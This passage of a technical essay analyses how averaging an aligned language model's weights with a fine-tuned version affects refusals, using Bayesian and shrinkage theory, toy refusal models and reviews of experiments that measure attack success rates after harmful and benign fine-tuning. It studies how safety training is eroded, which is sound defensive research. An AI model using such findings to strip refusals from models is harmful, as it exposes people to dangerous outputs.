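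*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) used this argument for models saved during a single training run. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) and *Rewarded soups* (2023) extended it to separately fine-tuned models that stay close together. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) gives a more specific condition, that the gradient of the outputs stops changing after the models' training paths separate. An aligned model and its fine-tuned version separate at θ0, so the gradient would have to stay constant throughout fine-tuning.

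A second-order gap can still be large. In the 2018 experiment on an image network, the class probabilities of successive saved models differed by 0.126 on average, and those of the weight-averaged model differed by 0.079 from the averaged predictions it was meant to approximate.

*Model soups* (2022) compared averaging the weights of 72 versions of CLIP, fine-tuned with different settings, with averaging their outputs. Averaging outputs was more accurate on ImageNet (81.2% against 80.0%), but averaging weights was more accurate on the related test sets (51.5% against 50.8%). For pairs of models, the two methods performed similarly when the learning rate was small, but averaging outputs did better when the learning rate was large and the weights had moved far.

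The paper also derives an approximation for the difference in loss between weight averaging and output averaging. One term favours output averaging and is large when the two original models' logits differ and the weight-averaged model is unsure of its answer. A harmful request that one model refuses and the other answers could easily meet both conditions, so close agreement between the two methods on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that they agree on harmful ones.

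### Averaging logits is not averaging probabilities

Even a perfect first-order match would not turn interpolation into Bayesian model averaging. Averaging logits multiplies probabilities:

p(y | x) ∝ p_θ0(y | x)^(1−α) × p_θft(y | x)^α.

*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) shows that this geometric average minimizes (1 − α)KL(p‖p_θ0) + αKL(p‖p_θft). The average is a compromise between the two distributions, and its formula does not include the probability that either model is true.

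The difference matters for refusals. Treat complying and refusing as the only two answers, and set α = 0.5.

| Aligned model complies | Fine-tuned model complies | Average of probabilities | Average of logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 25.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 99.99% | 50.5% | 91.0% |

Averaging logits favours whichever model is more confident. The combined model therefore still refuses when the aligned model is confident in refusing and the fine-tuned model is uncertain, but it complies when fine-tuning has made compliance nearly certain.

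### Fisher merging multiplies posteriors

The Fisher-weighted average in Matena and Raffel's *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* comes from multiplying distributions over weights. Each model contributes a Gaussian posterior with its Fisher information as the precision. For the aligned and fine-tuned models, with Fisher matrices F0 and F_ft, the merged weights maximize

(1 − α) log N(θ; θ0, F0⁻¹) + α log N(θ; θ_ft, F_ft⁻¹).

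Both terms are quadratic in θ, so setting the slope to zero gives

θ = [(1 − α)F0 + αF_ft]⁻¹ [(1 − α)F0 θ0 + αF_ft θ_ft].

If the precisions are equal, they cancel, leaving plain interpolation. The number of entries in a full Fisher matrix is the square of the number of weights, so Matena and Raffel keep only the diagonal, which gives each weight its own interpolation coefficient. With α = 0.5, a weight whose Fisher information is 9 in the aligned model and 1 in the fine-tuned model moves a tenth of the way from its aligned value to its fine-tuned value, or nine tenths if the Fisher values are swapped.

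Multiplying posteriors and adding them can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 have centres 10 apart. Their sum has two peaks, and its density halfway between them is less than a hundred-thousandth of the density at either peak. Their product has a single peak at that midpoint. The product assumes that both models are noisy estimates of one set of weights that suits both datasets. Models ten standard deviations apart are strong evidence against that assumption, but the formula still gives the midpoint, with no indication that the assumption is doubtful.

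The Gaussian shape is also doubtful. *Model Merging as Probabilistic Inference in Fine-Tuning Parameter Space* (2026) interprets plain and Fisher-weighted averaging as products of this kind. It reports that the implied distributions do not match the observed differences between merged and individually fine-tuned updates.

Fisher merging nevertheless did better than plain averaging in the original tests. Matena and Raffel repeated the interpolation experiment of Wortsman and colleagues with a smaller image model. At the interpolation coefficient that worked best on the related test sets, Fisher merging was about one percentage point more accurate on ImageNet than plain averaging. For groups of five fine-tuned text classifiers, it beat plain weight averaging and roughly matched averaging the models' output probabilities.

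None of these tests involved refusals. Applying the method to safety would also require an estimate of F0, which normally takes gradients on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Here those examples would come from safety data that users don't have. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) found in *Fishers for Free?* that the running averages of squared gradients kept by common optimizers work about as well as the usual estimate in six settings. Users could apply this to an aligned model only if its developer released those averages along with the weights.

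### Counting the aligned model twice

Multiplying posteriors makes sense when each rests on separate evidence. An aligned model and its fine-tuned version do not meet this condition well, because fine-tuning started from the aligned model. If the user fine-tuned with a penalty that represents a prior p(θ) centred on θ0, the fine-tuned posterior is proportional to p(θ)p(D | θ), and multiplying it by the prior again gives p(θ)²p(D | θ).

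In an example with one weight θ, the prior has precision 1 and centre 0, and the task loss is ½(θ − 2)². Penalized fine-tuning ends at θ = 1, which is already the correct posterior peak, and the posterior has precision 2. Multiplying this posterior by the prior moves the peak to 2/3, as if the prior had been twice as strong. Averaging the fine-tuned weight with the prior centre at α = 0.5 gives 0.5, as if the prior had been three times as strong.

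*Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, by Daheim and colleagues, keeps track of the prior. With one fine-tuned model, its weighted posterior is

p(θ)^(1−α) × p(θ | D)^α ∝ p(θ) × p(D | θ)^α.

The prior now counts once, and each task example counts as a fraction α of an example. If the prior has precision H0 and the task loss has curvature H, the peak is

θ = θ0 + α(H0 + αH)⁻¹(H0 + H)(θ_ft − θ0).

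At α = 1 this returns θ_ft, because a model fine-tuned with the right penalty needs no averaging. At α = 0.5 the example gives 2/3, since halving the data has the same effect on the peak as doubling the prior.

The "gradient matching" in the title refers to the error of plain interpolation. If θ* is the weighted posterior's true peak, then

θ* − [θ0 + α(θ_ft − θ0)] = −αH0⁻¹[∇L(θ*) − ∇L(θ_ft)].

Plain interpolation is exact only if the task loss has the same slope at θ* as at the fine-tuned weights. In the example, the slope is −4/3 at θ* and −1 at the fine-tuned weights, and interpolation gives 0.5 instead of 2/3, an error of 1/6. The corrected formula uses the curvature to estimate the change in slope.

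Daheim and colleagues tested the correction by adding four sentiment-classification tasks to a small language model. Adding the full displacements gave an average accuracy of 91.8%, and the corrected rule gave 94.5%, close to the 95.0% from training on all the data together. But multiplying the displacements by the best single scaling factor, chosen on the test data, gave 94.4% without the correction, so most of the gain came from getting the overall scale right. *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (2025) also finds that combining posteriors with a shared pretrained prior does not give the joint posterior, and derives an exact expression for the error.

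Ordinary fine-tuning has no explicit penalty, so averaging introduces the prior, as in the g-prior result, unless training stopped early and already kept the weights closer to θ0. Daheim and colleagues found that their method worked about as well on models trained without the penalty, and suggested early stopping as a possible reason. Counting the prior twice may help safety, since it moves the result closer to the aligned model, but α then no longer measures how much the user initially trusted that model.

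### The same structure over answers

KL-regularized training puts the prior on outputs, and its ideal result is a posterior with the reference model π0 as the prior. To prove this, Korbak and colleagues start from the usual objective, which is to maximize the expected reward minus β × KL(π‖π0). Write the posterior as

π*(y | x) = π0(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives, for each prompt,

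β log Z(x) − β × KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on π, so the best possible π is π*. Training only approximates π*, since there may be no network weights that produce it exactly.

Suppose the aligned model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, and that compliance earns a reward of 1 and refusal earns 0. At β = 0.5, the reward multiplies the odds of complying by e² ≈ 7.4, and compliance rises to about 7%. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, the same factor that 100 task examples produced earlier, and compliance rises to 99.6%. The prior is the same in both cases, so how well it limits the effect of a bad reward depends almost entirely on β.

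Here interpolation does have an exact Bayesian meaning. Averaging the log probabilities of π0 and π* gives

π0^(1−α) × (π0 exp(r/β))^α = π0 exp(αr/β),

before rescaling. This is the optimum for a KL penalty of strength β/α. Mixing the 99.6% model with the aligned one at α = 0.2 therefore brings compliance back to 7%, while α = 0.5 leaves it at 60%. As in the corrected merging rule, the prior counts once and α discounts the evidence.

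*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses this identity to try different KL strengths without retraining, by averaging the two models' logits during generation. This doubles the time and memory needed to produce an answer. The identity is exact for whole answers but only approximate when applied token by token, because rescaling the probabilities at each step is different from rescaling them once at the end. *DeRaDiff* (2026) makes a similar step-by-step approximation for image generators.

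Any fine-tuned model π_ft fits this formula if r is set to β log(π_ft/π0), provided that π0 gives every answer some probability. The Bayesian reading is therefore always possible, but it isn't always informative. For example, if ordinary fine-tuning accidentally changes the answers to harmful requests, that change counts as evidence under the formula, and a fraction α of it remains.

Averaging weights adds the approximation error from the earlier expansion, so it does not necessarily behave like a KL penalty. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), weight averaging gave a much better trade-off between alignment and forgetting than any of three KL penalties.

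### What α = 0.5 can mean

| Formalism | What α = 0.5 means | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | Each model is equally probable after seeing the data | Almost never true of a fixed α, and the average is over predictions |
| Product of Gaussian posteriors | Both models count equally as estimates of the same weights | Equal precision in every direction, and separate evidence behind each model |
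| Posterior with a shared prior | Each task example counts as half an example | The corrected formula replaces plain interpolation, and the loss is quadratic |
| KL-regularized training | The KL penalty is twice as strong | The user averages log probabilities over whole answers |

None of these readings guarantees that an interpolated model will refuse, but the expansion gives a testable prediction. If the logits are close to linear along the line between the two models, the log-odds of complying with a given request should change linearly as α goes from 0 to 1. Compliance that starts at 1% and ends at 50% should then be near 9% at α = 0.5. A result near 25% would look more like a mixture of the two models' answers, and a result below 1% or above 50% would mean that the linear approximation fails for that request.

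## Theory: what shrinkage predicts about keeping or losing safety

Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its starting model can improve performance on the new task, as Wortsman and colleagues found with CLIP. Shrinkage theory explains why, and the same arithmetic yields predictions about refusals. But better task accuracy is not evidence that safety was preserved, because the gain would appear whether or not the starting model was safe.

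### Bias, variance and the James–Stein result

Suppose the best value of a weight for the new task lies a distance μ from its aligned value, and fine-tuning on a finite dataset estimates it with noise of variance s². Keeping a fraction α of the estimated movement gives an expected squared error of

(1 − α)²μ² + α²s².

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from stopping short of the target. The second is the variance, which comes from chance features of the particular dataset. If μ and s are both 1, full fine-tuning has an error of 1 and an equal average has an error of 0.5. If μ is 3 and s is still 1, the equal average has an error of 2.5, which is worse than full fine-tuning. The best choice is α = μ²/(μ² + s²), but nobody knows μ in advance.

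In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a rule that sets the amount of shrinkage from the data. Let X be a list of p measurements with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, and let c be a fixed centre. They put the centre at zero, but moving the origin gives the general form:

c + (1 − (p − 2)/‖X − c‖²)(X − c).

The James–Stein rule shrinks the measurements less the further they lie from the centre. Using X itself as the estimate gives an expected total squared error of p. With three or more quantities to estimate, the James–Stein rule has a lower expected error than this, whatever the true values are. The table compares the rule with a fixed average for p = 10.

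| Squared distance from centre to true values | No shrinkage | James–Stein | Fixed α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.4 | 27.5 |

Weight interpolation with a preset α behaves as in the last column, so it has no such guarantee. The James–Stein rule has one because it almost stops shrinking when the measurements are far from the centre. That protects accuracy on the task but is wrong for safety, since a model that has moved far from its aligned weights may be the one that most needs shrinkage.

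The guarantee also holds for every centre toward which the estimate is shrunk, including the weights of a model that complies with every harmful request. Pulling the estimate toward any nearby point removes some noise. A better task score after averaging therefore gives no information about whether the starting model or the average is safe.

Shrinkage can also make some individual estimates worse even as it lowers the total error, as Vassend, Sober and Fitelson stress in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein’s Paradox*. In the standard example, statisticians used the first 45 times at bat of 18 baseball players to predict their batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season. According to Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, shrinking toward the group average cut the mean squared error by 71%. But the prediction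 for Roberto Clemente, the best hitter, got slightly worse. He hit 0.400 in his first 45 times at bat and 0.346 over the rest of the season. The shrunken prediction of 0.290 missed by 0.056, while the unshrunken one missed by 0.054.

Refusal could be the same kind of exception. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a model can stop refusing entirely while its average error over all prompts hardly changes.

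### Averaging as a cure for overfitting

*Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Hao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies the bias–variance argument to averaging a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version. Its theory uses two linear regression tasks. Fitting the first gives the pretrained weights, θ0. The true coefficients of the two tasks share a common part, and the second task adds a random difference with variance ζ to each coefficient. The second task has n training examples, whose outcomes contain noise of variance σ². There are far more coefficients than examples, so fine-tuning can fit every outcome exactly, including the noise.

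Unpenalized fine-tuning chooses the exact fit closest to θ0. Fine-tuning with a start-point penalty of strength λ gives

θ_λ = θ0 + Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹(y − Xθ0),

where X and y hold the inputs and outcomes of the second task. (The paper's printed objective implies λ where this formula has nλ, and its printed solution omits the leading θ0. The theorem fits the version given here.) The averaged estimator interpolates between θ0 and θ_λ with coefficient α.

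The main theorem compares expected squared errors, using the threshold λ′ = σ²/(nζ). It assumes a few sharp directions and many nearly flat ones, a second task that uses only some of the first task's directions, and noise that is not negligible. Under these conditions, three results hold with high probability:

- For any λ up to 2λ′, the penalized model has a lower error on the new task than the unpenalized one, which in turn beats the pretrained model.
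- For the same values of λ, averaging the penalized model with the pretrained one further reduces the sum of the errors on the two tasks. This holds for α from α′(λ)/2 up to, but not including, 1, where α′(λ) is a limit that depends on the data.
- For λ strictly below λ′, averaging also reduces the error on the new task alone, provided α is at least α′(λ) and less than 1.

The threshold λ′ is the best penalty in the Bayesian sense. A squared penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior, as described earlier, so if task differences have variance ζ, the best penalty satisfies nλ = σ²/ζ, which gives λ = λ′. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, give the same ratio of noise variance to signal variance as the best strength for a squared penalty in linear regression. They add that no algorithm can achieve lower expected error when the noise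 and coefficients are Gaussian.

The third result therefore means that averaging helps on the new task when the penalty was too weak. As λ rises to λ′, the limit α′(λ) rises to 1 and the range of helpful averages disappears. Hao and colleagues conclude that averaging handles the trade-off more effectively than regularization, but their theorem does not show that the best average beats the best penalty on the new task. If the differences are Gaussian, the best average cannot beat the best penalty on that task.

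An example with two directions shows how much more a penalty can reduce error than averaging can. Suppose the task's curvatures are 100 and 1, σ² and ζ are both 1, and the squared error in each direction is weighted by its curvature. Unpenalized fine-tuning then has an expected error of 2. The best penalty lowers this to 1.49, but averaging the unpenalized model with θ0 lowers it only to 1.96, even at the best α of 0.98. Most of the avoidable noise is in the flat direction, and a single α can't remove it without also giving up useful movement in the sharp direction.

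Averaging has a better case when both tasks count. Let u be the movement away from θ0 and δ the true difference between the tasks. If θ0 is nearly perfect on the first task, the two errors add up to

‖u − δ‖² + ‖u‖² = 2‖u − δ/2‖² + ½‖δ‖²,

with each direction weighted by its curvature. The best u is half of the best estimate of δ. A user can obtain it by training with the penalty λ′ and then averaging at α = 0.5, and no single start-point penalty matches this when the curvatures differ. But the calculation relies on an assumption in the theorem, that both tasks have the same curvature in the directions the new task uses. Interpolation already did best in that situation in the earlier comparison with a safety loss. Nobody has shown that refusals and a typical fine-tuning task share their curvature in this way.

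### The experiments on Dolly

Hao and colleagues also fine-tuned three base models, which had not yet had safety training, on Dolly, a collection of instructions for tasks such as summarizing and creative writing. They scored the results with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10. They chose the penalty strength and α based on the loss on 600 validation examples that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the benchmark.

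| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Start-point penalty | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| Start-point penalty, then averaging | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |
| Penalty toward zero | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| Penalty toward zero, then averaging | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |

Averaging raised the score in all six comparisons, but some of the gains are small. Across five random seeds, one averaged Llama setting scored between 5.84 and 6.01, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Adding averaging to the start-point penalty on that model raised the score by 0.07, which is within the noise for a difference between two single runs. The gains of 0.16 to 0.29 on the other two models are more convincing.

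On two of the three models, a penalty that pulls weights toward zero did better than one that pulls them toward their starting values. This is some evidence against the idea that regularization helps by preserving what the model had learned before fine-tuning. Hao and colleagues say the choice of penalty needs more study.

The retention tests covered general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. Averaged Llama models kept more of these abilities at a given MT-Bench score, especially for α above 0.5. With LoRA, averaging raised the MT-Bench score from 5.83 to 5.99 but changed the two retention scores by less than 0.2 percentage points.

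In a simulation of the new task alone, averaging also beat the penalty, but λ was set to 10⁻⁷ to imitate a user who cannot find the best value. The threshold λ′ is about 0.02 for the simulated data, so there was almost no penalty. The result is consistent with the theorem and supports using averaging to compensate for weak regularization.

None of these tests included a harmful request, and a base model has little refusal behaviour to lose. The results are evidence about overfitting and general forgetting, and any claim about safety needs a separate argument.

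### A toy model of refusal

The following model applies shrinkage to refusal directly. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from measurements of any language model.

Let the aligned model's log-odds of refusing a harmful request be +4, which is a refusal probability of 98%. Give this prior the weight of 50 examples. Each harmful training example, in which the model complies, pulls the log-odds toward −4. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the log-odds after m such examples are the weighted average

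(50 × 4 + m × (−4))/(50 + m).

The refusal probability is 94% after 10 examples, 79% after 25, 50% after 50 and 21% after 100. The early drop looks small because a change in log-odds has little effect on a probability near 100%. The log-odds have already fallen by a third after 10 examples, so a test that counts refusals would understate how far the model has moved from the prior.

### Five predictions

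1. The loss of safety depends on the number of contrary examples relative to the strength of the prior, and not on their share of the dataset. In the toy model, 50 harmful examples bring refusal down to 50% whether they come alone or among 10,000 neutral ones, because neutral examples carry no evidence about refusal. A fair test has to keep the prior's strength fixed. With an averaged loss and an unchanged penalty setting, a prior worth 50 examples in a dataset of 100 is worth 5,000 in a dataset of 10,000, and refusal then stays at 98%. Fixing the number of training steps has a similar effect, since the model sees each harmful example less often.

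2. Safety changes smoothly with α. If fine-tuning has taken the log-odds all the way to −4, the interpolated model's log-odds are 4 − 8α, so refusal is 88% at α = 0.25, 50% at 0.5 and 12% at 0.75. The curve is S-shaped but has no sudden break. This relies on the same linear approximation as the earlier prediction for compliance.

3. More alignment training means slower loss. If it raises the prior's weight from 50 examples to 500, refusal after 100 harmful examples is 94% instead of 21%.

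4. Data that carry no evidence about safety leave it intact. However many such examples the user adds, the log-odds stay at +4.

5. A prior strong enough to resist contrary data also blocks harmless tasks that are far from it. Suppose the aligned model has log-odds of −4 for using a certain report format, and the user supplies 100 examples that pull toward +4. With a prior weight of 50, the model adopts the format 79% of the time. With the weight of 500 that preserved refusals, it does so only 6% of the time. Protecting one without blocking the other requires different weights for the two behaviours, and therefore some information about which changes affect safety.

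There is already evidence for and against the prediction about alignment training. *LoX* (2025) reports results for models that were aligned with different amounts of data and then fine-tuned on GSM8K. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 33% for the model aligned with 22,500 examples and 15% for the one aligned with 65,600. The model with more alignment data kept more of its safety, as predicted. But mathematics problems carry no obvious evidence about refusal, so rates this high also cast some doubt on the prediction about silent data.

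In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a rival account in which pretraining is a stronger prior than alignment. They treat a language model as a compressor of all the data it has learned from. Their theorem says that training on a small new dataset worsens the compression of every older dataset, and does so faster for smaller ones, at a rate inversely related to their size. Alignment data are usually far scarcer than pretraining data, so alignment should degrade much faster than what the model learned in pretraining. They compare this to two springs in series, where the softer one stretches more.

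This size law also predicts that a larger alignment set should make a model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. But Ji and colleagues report a "rebound", in which more deeply aligned models return faster to their pretrained behaviour under reverse fine-tuning. This need not contradict shrinkage. For example, suppose two models each have a prior weight of 50, and their log-odds of refusing start at +4 and +2. After 25 harmful examples, the first has dropped by 2.67 and the second by 2, but the first still refuses more often (79% against 50%). Shrinkage would fail if the more thoroughly aligned model ended up less safe than the other after the same harmful training.

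The prediction for data that carry no information about safety depends on how separate the task and safety are inside the network. In a linear model, fine-tuning does not change any direction that the task inputs do not reach, but *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that this protection can fail in real fine-tuning. The first updates may be almost perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the loss can then bend the path toward them. The paper proves that alignment must degrade under certain geometric conditions. A bending path violates the assumption of fixed curvature, so changing the prior's tails would not correct the prediction.

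### If the prior has heavy tails

The toy model's gradual decline comes from its Gaussian prior. When a Gaussian prior and Gaussian data disagree, the posterior settles between them, in a region that neither source supports (Gagnon, 2021, *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*). A heavy-tailed prior gives more probability to values far from its centre. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012), a review of 50 years of work, reports that heavy-tailed models typically favour one source as the conflict grows and eventually reject the other wholly or in part.

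The baseball data show the difference on a small scale. With a Gaussian prior, every player's estimate moves the same proportion of the way to the group average. Pericchi and Perez replaced it with a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails. The prediction for Clemente rose from 0.290 to 0.314, and the total squared error fell by 5%. Estimates for players near the average still moved toward it about as much as before.

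The change is much larger in the refusal model. Here the Gaussian prior has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, and the Cauchy prior has the same centre and the same curvature there. The table gives the refusal probability at the peak of each posterior.

| Harmful examples | Gaussian prior | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 95% |
| 6 | 96% | 31% |
| 10 | 94% | 7% |
| 50 | 50% | 2% |

The first five examples move the posterior peak by about the same small amount under both priors. Under the Cauchy prior, the sixth makes the peak jump most of the way to the value that best fits the harmful data.

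Statisticians usually regard this as a success because they want trustworthy data to override a mistaken prior, and Gagnon explicitly assumes that the data can be trusted. That assumption fails in harmful fine-tuning. A heavy-tailed model of the *data* would work better there because it could reject a few harmful examples as outliers, but ordinary fine-tuning has no such mechanism.

A heavy-tailed prior weakens the fifth prediction most. Fine-tuning could then learn a harmless task whose solution lies far from the aligned model, even if the prior strongly resisted small changes, but harmful data could overcome the prior in the same way. The number of contrary examples would still matter more than their share of the data, but safety would drop suddenly at a threshold instead of declining gradually. Refusal could still change smoothly with α along the line between two fixed models, yet fall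 suddenly as the user added harmful data or weakened the penalty.

More alignment training would probably still help, at least if it narrows the prior. Gagnon finds that an overconfident prior, meaning a very narrow and slightly off-centre one, is difficult for data to override even with Student tails, a common heavy-tailed choice. Data reliably overrode the prior only when its tails did not fall at all.

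Researchers can distinguish a weak Gaussian prior from a heavy-tailed one by how refusal declines as harmful examples are added. In the Gaussian toy model, refusal depends only on the ratio of harmful examples to prior weight, so cutting it from 94% to 21% takes ten times as many examples, however weak the prior is. With the heavy-tailed Cauchy prior, doubling the number of examples cuts refusal from 95% to 7%.

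## Experiments that average aligned and fine-tuned weights

Farn and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmless tasks: step-by-step reasoning, answering patients' questions, writing code and calling software tools. They then measured how much safety each model kept when its weights were moved part of the way back to θ0.

### Interpolation without safety data

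Each run used LoRA of rank 8 on every linear layer, and the scores are averages over three random seeds. To measure safety, the team used 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 330 from HEx-PHI, and the WildGuard classifier was used to identify harmful answers. They tried nine values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the one with the best validation score on the task. They used the same method to tune two standard remedies for overfitting: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which shrinks the trained weights slightly at every step.

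The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI in percent. The first four columns are for LLaMA, with the task score in brackets, and the last column is the average over all twelve model-task pairs.

| | Reasoning | Medical | Code | Tool use | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 1.2 (61.3) | 1.2 (0.524) | 1.2 (71.6) | 1.2 (0.898) | 3.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.4 (67.8) | 38.9 (0.571) | 11.7 (74.2) | 3.5 (0.899) | 10.1 |
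| Weight decay | 30.7 (67.9) | 32.2 (0.574) | 8.1 (73.5) | 3.2 (0.928) | 11.7 |
| Dropout | 36.0 (67.8) | 31.4 (0.574) | 8.2 (73.6) | 1.9 (0.927) | 12.2 |
| Interpolation | 6.4 (69.2) | 4.1 (0.574) | 4.3 (75.3) | 2.4 (0.927) | 5.2 |

Interpolation lowered the HEx-PHI rate in ten of the twelve pairs compared with plain fine-tuning, and roughly halved the average rate. It also raised the task score in nine pairs and lowered it by at most 0.003 in the other three. Shrinkage theory predicts such task gains when fine-tuning has overfitted, and Hao and colleagues saw them on Dolly.

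Most of the safety gain comes from LLaMA, whose average rate of harmful answers fell from 16.6% to 4.3%. Qwen's fell only from 11.6% to 10.2%, but its aligned model already gave harmful answers to 9.1% of the requests. Gemma lost little safety during fine-tuning. Size had no consistent effect in additional runs with Qwen models of 1.5 and 3 billion weights and a Gemma model of 9 billion. Fine-tuning did more damage to the smaller Qwen models, whereas the larger Gemma model was damaged more than the smaller one. Interpolation helped at every size.

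Averaging also restored an ability unrelated to safety. Fine-tuning had made LLaMA worse at following precise formatting instructions, especially on the reasoning and medical data, and interpolation brought this ability nearly back to its original level. A general pull toward θ0 should have this effect because it applies to everything the aligned model had learned, including refusals. Safety recovered unevenly across types of harm, and averaging did not help at all in some HEx-PHI categories.

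Early stopping probably contributed too. Farn and colleagues originally trained for three passes over the data but found that the models did better on the tasks earlier. The reported models for reasoning, medicine and code come from step 500, when they had trained on 4,000 of their 9,000 examples, at eight per step. By the earlier analysis, such short training already limits movement in flat directions, so the fine-tuned models were partly shrunk before averaging.

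The experiment also shows the risk of choosing α without measuring safety. Farn and colleagues repeated it with SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. For LLaMA on the medical task, SLERP left the HEx-PHI rate at 24.3%, six times the rate with linear interpolation, while its task score was only 0.005 higher. Validation probably picked a larger α for SLERP, which is a more likely explanation than the shape of the path. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) used the same merging software, which switches to linear interpolation when two sets of weights are nearly parallel. Its original and fine-tuned weights were so close to parallel that SLERP and linear merging gave almost identical results. If validation did pick a larger α for LLaMA, that choice raised the HEx-PHI rate by twenty percentage points for a task gain too small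 for most users to notice.

### Was weight decay a fair test?

With LoRA, weight decay pulls the model toward the aligned weights θ0, as a prior centred on θ0 would, rather than pulling all the weights toward zero as it normally does. It shrinks the factors B and A, and when their product is zero the model is exactly the aligned one. The comparison therefore looks like a direct test of whether averaging and a penalty toward θ0 are equivalent, and averaging clearly did better.

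But the decay was far too weak for that. At every step, AdamW multiplies each trainable number by 1 − (learning rate × decay coefficient). With a learning rate of 0.0001 and the strongest coefficient tested, 0.5, this factor is 0.99995. After 500 steps, it shrinks B and A by at most 2.5% each, and their product by about 5%. If we ignore the gradient's response, the strongest decay was comparable to interpolation with α = 0.95. Halving the product in 500 steps would take a coefficient of about 7.

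Even strong decay on the factors B and A would be a different prior from the Gaussian one. If B and A were single numbers with product δ, the smallest possible value of B² + A² would be 2|δ|. The decay penalty therefore grows in proportion to the size of the weight change, while the penalty on distance from the starting weights grows with the square of that size.

This comparison therefore provides little evidence about equivalence, though it may reveal more about how unstable refusals are. On LLaMA's reasoning task, weight decay raised the AdvBench rate from 4.3% to 15.4% while the task score stayed at about 67.8%. A pull of a few percent toward the aligned model should not have tripled the rate. The more probable cause is that training runs with nearly the same task score can differ widely in safety, in which case averages over three seeds are rough estimates.

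### Gentler training and a moving average

Some of the safety loss can be avoided without averaging weights. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), a different group from Kim, Won and colleagues, argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the damage. When they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with settings from earlier work by Qi and colleagues, 16% of harmful requests succeeded. Changing the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples processed together) and gradient accumulation (adding up gradients from several batches before each update) reduced this to 4.6%. They trained for more passes when the gentler settings slowed learning, and the general helpfulness score did not fall.

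The choice of dataset mattered even more. With 15,000 examples from ORCA, another collection of instructions and answers, the attack success rate was 0%, and with 50,000 it was 0.2%. With about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, it was 18.5%. Kim and colleagues suggest that ORCA resembles safety data more closely, but the similarity scores were 0.013 for ORCA and 0.002 to 0.005 for the other datasets, and they concede that such low values are unlikely to explain the difference.

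They then added a moving average of the weights. If θ_t is the model after training step t, the average is

θ_EMA,t = η θ_EMA,t−1 + (1 − η)θ_t,

where η is now the share of the old average and not the learning rate. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Utility is the MT-Bench score, and "rehearsal" mixes safety examples into the training.

| | Dolly: utility | Dolly: ASR | Alpaca: utility | Alpaca: ASR |
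|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 4.46 | 16.0% | 4.98 | 18.5% |
| Best training settings | 4.89 | 4.6% | 4.67 | 8.1% |
| Squared (L2) penalty | 3.81 | 14.4% | 4.13 | 18.5% |
| Rehearsal with safety data | 4.30 | 4.8% | 4.97 | 9.8% |
| Moving average | 4.33 | 2.7% | 5.38 | 3.1% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the result to the original weights, which the average is supposed to retain. Expanding the rule shows how little of them remains:

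θ_EMA,t = η^t θ0 + (1 − η)(θ_t + ηθ_t−1 + … + η^(t−1)θ_1).

After t steps, the aligned model's share of the average is η^t. Even with η = 0.99, a typical value for slow averages, its share is 0.7% after 500 steps. The experiments used much smaller values. Their description lists η = 0.1, but a comparison of settings lists 0.25 for the same Dolly result. At 0.25, the aligned model's share drops below 0.1% after five steps, and the latest weights make up three quarters of the average.

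Something else must then preserve safety. If ordinary training continues alongside the average, the averaged weights trail the latest ones by only a third of a step, so they should behave almost exactly like the plain fine-tuned model, which has an attack success rate of 16%.

Perhaps each new step starts from the average, in which case the rule just multiplies the step size by 1 − η. That would agree with the finding about learning rates, but with η = 0.01 the step shrinks by only 1%, which is too little to explain why the attack success rate fell to 10.2%.

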